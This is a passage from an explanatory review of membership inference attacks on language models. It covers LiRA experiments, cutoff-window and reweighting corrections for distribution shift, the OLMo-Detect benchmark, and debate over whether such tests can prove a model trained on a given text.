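Near-random results on pretraining data could mean that a single exposure leaves almost nothing to detect or that the attacks are too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility with one of the strongest known attacks in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. Three members of the Imperial group, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, co-wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

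The attack, LiRA, needs many reference models. Hayes and colleagues drew a large set of texts from C4 and trained each reference model on a random half, so about half of the models had trained on any given text. For each text, LiRA fits one probability distribution to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of the models that did not. It then computes which distribution better fits the target model's loss on that text. The losses of the models that did not train on a text measure how hard it is to predict without having trained on it, which the zlib score or a single reference model can only approximate.

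In most experiments, the researchers used 128 reference models for each attack. They trained over 4,000 in total, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and an architecture like GPT-2's. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and made one pass through the data.

LiRA clearly did better than chance, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699, and was 0.553 for the largest model, with no steady trend in between. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, however, larger models were more vulnerable, as one would expect if greater capacity allows more memorization.

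Repeating training data made the attacks more successful here as well. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, although the total amount of training was the same. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes through its full dataset.

The weak attacks therefore missed some of what a stronger attack can detect, but not much. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less computation could achieve in the same setting. An outsider would struggle to match even these results, because LiRA requires similar training data, knowledge of the developer's training method and the money to train many comparable models. But the bound comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and the Hubble results are a reason for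 caution about applying it to much larger models or to texts that occur many times in the training data.

Detecting membership is also different from getting a model to reproduce a text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for membership, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50. The highest probability was below 1%, and for most of the texts it was practically zero.

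An attack with a respectable AUC can still be unreliable on individual texts. To measure this, the researchers trained a model with 302 million parameters 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The dataset was much smaller than the efficient size for this model, which made the attack unusually strong. Its AUC averaged 0.752 and hardly varied between copies.

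At a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The share was only about 0.03% among non-members, because the threshold was set so that nearly all of them fell well below it. Even among the members that the attack correctly detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% had verdicts that were indistinguishable from coin flips.

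Part of the reason may be that models forget texts they saw early in training. Texts from late in training were easier to detect, so a text could be detectable in only one of two copies of a model merely because the training data had been shuffled differently. An author who tested a model for their book might get a positive result after one training run and a negative one after another, even though the developer had used the book in both.

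## Tests where training data were not randomized

Companies that deploy language models rarely publish a random held-out set, and outsiders cannot create one after training. Outsiders can still compare texts the model trained on with texts it didn't, if they account for the differences between the two groups. Such a comparison could show whether one model memorizes more than another, or help set an attack's threshold before anyone uses the attack on texts of unknown membership. Meeus and colleagues discuss three ways to make the comparison fairer.

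### Comparing texts on either side of a cutoff

Economists use regression discontinuity designs to study policies that nobody assigned at random. For example, if families qualify for a benefit when their income falls below a certain level, those just below it closely resemble those just above it, so comparing the two groups comes close to a randomized experiment. Meeus and colleagues apply this design to the date when a model's training data end. Papers posted in the month before that date should look much like papers posted in the month after it, but only the earlier ones can be in the training data.

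The group also tested OpenLLaMA-7B, whose arXiv training data end in February 2023. The members came from the 13,155 papers of that month, and the non-members from the 16,213 papers of March. The group used only papers of at least 5,000 words and split the first 5,000 words of each into 25 sequences of 200 words. A word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.534 (standard deviation 0.027) at distinguishing members from non-members, down from 0.690 on the group's earlier arXiv dataset.

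The group attacked both single sequences and whole papers. To score a paper, it mostly followed the method of Shi and colleagues. It chose the threshold that best separated member from non-member sequences, then calculated the share of the paper's 25 sequences that an attack flagged as members. It also ran four variants of its own document-level attack. For comparison, it repeated the tests on a random split of arXiv papers from the Pile, with a Pythia model as the target. The table gives the AUCs.

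| Attack | Random split, sequences | Random split, papers | Cutoff window, sequences | Cutoff window, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.522 | 0.527 | 0.497 | 0.512 |
| zlib | 0.527 | 0.541 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Reference model | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.501 | 0.496 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.519 | 0.520 | 0.499 | 0.494 |
| Imperial attack, best variant | – | 0.548 | – | 0.522 |

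On papers from around the cutoff, no attack did better than counting words. The Imperial attack (last row) had reached 0.678 on OpenLLaMA when the member papers came from many different years, but most of that advantage disappeared once the dates were close together.

Meeus and colleagues recommend the random split of arXiv papers as the main benchmark for document-level attacks, with the cutoff window as a supplement. The name "regression discontinuity" doesn't quite fit the cutoff test. A full regression discontinuity design fits a trend on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between them, which separates a sudden change from gradual drift. The group fits no regression and compares two narrow windows, so any drift between February and March remains in the result. Both versions also assume that nothing else changes at the cutoff, but the mentions of GPT-4 in the March papers show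 that something did.

The test requires many texts from before and after a known cutoff, which may be well before the model's release. arXiv, which adds more than 10,000 papers a month, and news sites publish enough, but an author of crime novels does not. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that a stated cutoff may describe only the newest data. If a developer last copied a newspaper's website in 2022, articles from just before a 2023 cutoff are not members, and an AUC of 0.5 is not evidence about the older articles. OpenLLaMA's training data are public, so it does not have this problem, but most commercial models do.

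Zhang and colleagues also note that recent texts have had little time to spread across the web, so few of them are repeated many times in the training data. A test that uses texts from near the training cutoff could therefore leave out the texts that a model has memorized most strongly.

### Adjusting for the differences

Another option is to accept that the texts differ and require an attack to beat the model-less baseline. On WikiMIA, counting words gives an AUC of 0.99, so even an attack that detects memorization would probably fail. Beating a low baseline is easier but is weaker evidence of memorization, because the attack may be using differences between the texts that word counts miss.

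Researchers can also select texts so that members and non-members are more alike. Meeus and colleagues review two such methods, which Eichler and colleagues proposed in 2024. One selects groups with similar n-gram frequencies, and the other builds datasets on which model-less classifiers do poorly. Both remove the differences that researchers thought to measure, but they can miss others, and the selection can introduce new ones, as the filtering of MIMIR did.

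In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) keep the texts and adjust the calculation instead. They treat training on a text like giving a patient a drug, with membership as the treatment and the attack's score as the outcome. Each text has two possible scores, $Y(1)$ if the model trains on it and $Y(0)$ if it does not, and they define memorization as the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody can observe both scores for one text in one model. Random assignment solves this for averages, because the non-members' average score then estimates what the members would have averaged without training. A test on texts gathered after a model's release is an observational study, so it is open to confounding, in which differences between the texts can affect both membership and the score.

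Suppose that old-style texts score 0.7 and new-style texts score 0.3, whether or not the model trained on them. If 80 of 100 members are old-style but only 20 of 100 non-members are, the members average 0.62 and the non-members 0.38. This gap of 0.24 comes entirely from style, since members and non-members of the same style score the same.

Even and colleagues remove such a gap by giving more weight to non-members that resemble members. They train a classifier to estimate $\hat\pi(x)$, the probability that a text with features $x$ is a member, and compute

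$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{members}} Y_i - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{non-members}} \frac{\hat\pi(X_i)}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\,Y_i$$

where $n_1$ is the number of members. In the example, an old-style text has a 0.8 probability of being a member, so each old-style non-member gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each new-style non-member gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted average for non-members rises to 0.62, and the gap vanishes. The same weights can correct the false positive rate at every threshold, which gives a corrected AUC.

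This works only if every kind of text found among the members could also have appeared among the non-members, which statisticians call the overlap assumption. WikiMIA comes close to violating it, since a classifier can tell from the dates in nearly every text whether it is a member. If no non-members resemble the older members, weighting cannot make the two groups comparable. A non-member with an estimated membership probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a handful of unusual texts could determine the result. At a probability of 1, the weight is undefined.

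The classifier also has to capture every difference that affects the score. In a linear regression simulation where the correct AUC was 0.561, drawing non-members from a shifted distribution raised the measured AUC to 0.669. Weighting by the true membership probabilities brought it back to 0.562, but weighting by estimated probabilities only lowered it to 0.595, leaving nearly a third of the inflation.

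For language models, the most informative test used titles of White House press statements. Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on a random half of the titles from the Biden administration. The other half served as proper non-members, and titles from Trump's second term served as shifted ones. The loss attack had an AUC of about 0.6 with the proper non-members and above 0.95 with the shifted ones. The correction lowered the AUC with the shifted ones to about 0.6. The classifier used to compute the correction's weights used only words that occur in at least 13% of titles. A finer classifier might have separated the two administrations so well that too little overlap remained for the correction.

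They also attacked a pretrained Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on six parts of MIMIR. The correction removed most of the apparent signal where filtering had made the non-members unusual, as with arXiv papers and GitHub code, but changed little where the shift was small, as with Wikipedia. This agrees with the near-chance results on random splits.

*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which is meant for cases where members and non-members overlap poorly. It uses the available non-members to learn how a text's attack score depends on its content, then predicts what the members would have scored if the model had not been trained on them. To estimate the error of these predictions, the method learns from the non-members least like the members, predicts the scores of the non-members most like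 the members, and compares those predictions with the real scores. It then subtracts the expected error from its estimate of privacy loss.

In their language test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on arXiv papers from February 2023 and used papers from February 2026 as non-members. They estimated a lower bound on $\mu$, a measure of privacy loss that is zero when nobody can tell whether a record was used. The bound was 1.49 with proper non-members, and their two corrected versions gave 1.37 and 1.39. That is impressive for a gap of three years, but the signal is strong in a fine-tuned model. They acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee under assumptions an auditor could realistically check.

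Correcting for differences between the texts adds noise, which makes a weak signal harder to detect. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested for benchmark contamination with classifiers trained on a model's internal activations and subtracted an estimate of the result that differences between the texts alone would produce. In audits of deliberately contaminated models, the variation in that estimate was 1.30 to 1.56 times the random variation the test allowed for. The only apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty of the correction.

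### Matching the texts in advance

Researchers with access to the whole training corpus can choose members and non-members that are alike from the start. *OLMo-Detect* does this for OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It covers nine sources of text, from web pages used in pretraining to the conversations and mathematics problems used in later stages of training.

The non-members come from the same sources as the training data. Some were left out because OLMo 2's developers kept only texts above a quality threshold. For sources filtered this way, the benchmark takes non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. Among web pages, for example, the average quality score is 0.01809 for non-members and 0.01811 for members. This resembles the Imperial group's cutoff test, with quality in place of time. A search algorithm then selects a set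 of members whose word frequencies, total length and, where timestamps exist, dates match those of the non-members. The benchmark also drops any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token runs occur in the training corpus.

After matching, the word-counting classifier had an average AUC of 0.50. The best attack without labeled examples was zlib, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. The best attack trained on labeled examples also reached 0.68.

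To test the effect of the matching, the researchers replaced the matched members with a similar number of randomly chosen members with a similar total length. The AUCs changed by up to 0.42, and some fell. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss attack rose by 0.29, while that of zlib fell by 0.31. A distribution shift can therefore make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is, and it can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

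An AUC of 0.68 is well above the 0.468 to 0.539 that Meeus and colleagues found on MIMIR. Much of the difference comes from mathematics problems in purpose-built collections. The eight most effective attacks averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. On pretraining data alone, which is the fairer comparison with MIMIR, the zlib attack scored 0.59.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, those eight attacks averaged 0.88, which looks like real detection. Randomly chosen members already matched the non-members closely in wording, so there was little shift to remove. The average GSM8K member occurred six times in the training data, but repetition does not fully explain the result, since the web pages occurred nine times on average and were much harder to detect. However, exact counts may understate exposure if the corpus also contained reworded versions of the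 problems.

The smaller gap on pretraining data is harder to interpret. The benchmark's web pages average about 1,400 tokens, while most earlier tests used sequences of at most 256, and longer texts provide more evidence for an attack. The benchmark's filter is also stricter than the one used for the light version of MIMIR, which makes membership clearer. But this filter is one-sided too, and it removes non-members that contain many common phrases. Matching word frequencies does not correct for this, because two texts can use the same words equally often while only one contains stock phrases that any language model can easily predict. A word-counting classifier would miss that difference too. Running the attacks on a model trained on neither group would help identify the cause of the gap, since any AUC above 0.5 would have to come from differences between the texts.

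### Whether an attack can prove training

A novelist who accuses a developer of using a book has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent developer. Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership inference attack on ordinary text can show this for a large commercial model. They treat the accusation as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the developer trained on its collected data $D$ without the text $x$. The false positive rate is

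$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

where $f$ is a model trained without $x$, $T(f,x)$ is the attack's score, and $S$ is the set of scores that lead to an accusation. To measure this rate, someone would have to train many models without the book. Outsiders know neither the data nor the training method, and repeating the training would cost too much even if they did.

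Researchers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on one model with many texts the model never trained on. This rate can differ from the chance that the test is wrong about a particular text. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text whose loss, under a model that never trained on it, is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, depending on randomness in training. Every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A test that flags texts with a loss below 0.5 as training data would be wrong about this text half the time, but its false positive rate on the other texts would be zero.

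In the repeated training runs by Hayes and colleagues, hardly any non-members received effectively random verdicts, so such extreme cases may be rare. But those runs used a small model in a laboratory, and a developer accused in court could reasonably ask for evidence about its own model.

Maini and colleagues propose dataset inference, which tries to obtain stronger evidence by testing many passages together. Signals too weak to identify one passage as training data can add up over a thousand. An author supplies published passages that the developer may have used and comparable unpublished passages, such as drafts. A trusted third party runs many attacks on half of each group and fits a linear model that combines the scores to separate published from unpublished text. The third party then applies this model to the other halves and uses a t-test to check whether the average results differ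 between the two groups.

On the Pile, Maini and colleagues obtained p-values below 0.1 for every source when they compared training data with held-out data, and above 0.5 when they compared two held-out sets, so the method raised no false alarms there. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation. The Pile also includes unseen text from the same distribution as the training data, which authors seldom have. If an author used drafts as the held-out text, the linear model could learn that a published chapter is usually more polished than its drafts.

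Zhang and colleagues' deeper objection applies even to perfectly comparable drafts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps the reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the Leo Osborne version, because publication changed the rest of the web. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

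They accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. First, a publisher can add a random number to each article before release and later check how the model ranks that number among the $N$ possibilities. If the model never trained on the number, and nothing else in its training data depends on it, the chance that it ranks in the top $k$ is at most $k/N$. The Imperial group's copyright traps could support the same calculation. Second, a publisher can watermark its text with a random key. Third, anyone can show that the model reproduces a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

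Even and colleagues reply that planted numbers and watermarks require action before training and some trust in the developer, and that extracting text is much harder than detecting membership. They conclude that valid tests are still needed after release. Their own method does not refute the impossibility argument, because it estimates the average effect of training over a population of texts and cannot establish what happened to any one of them. It also starts from texts already known to be members, but membership is what an author and a developer dispute.
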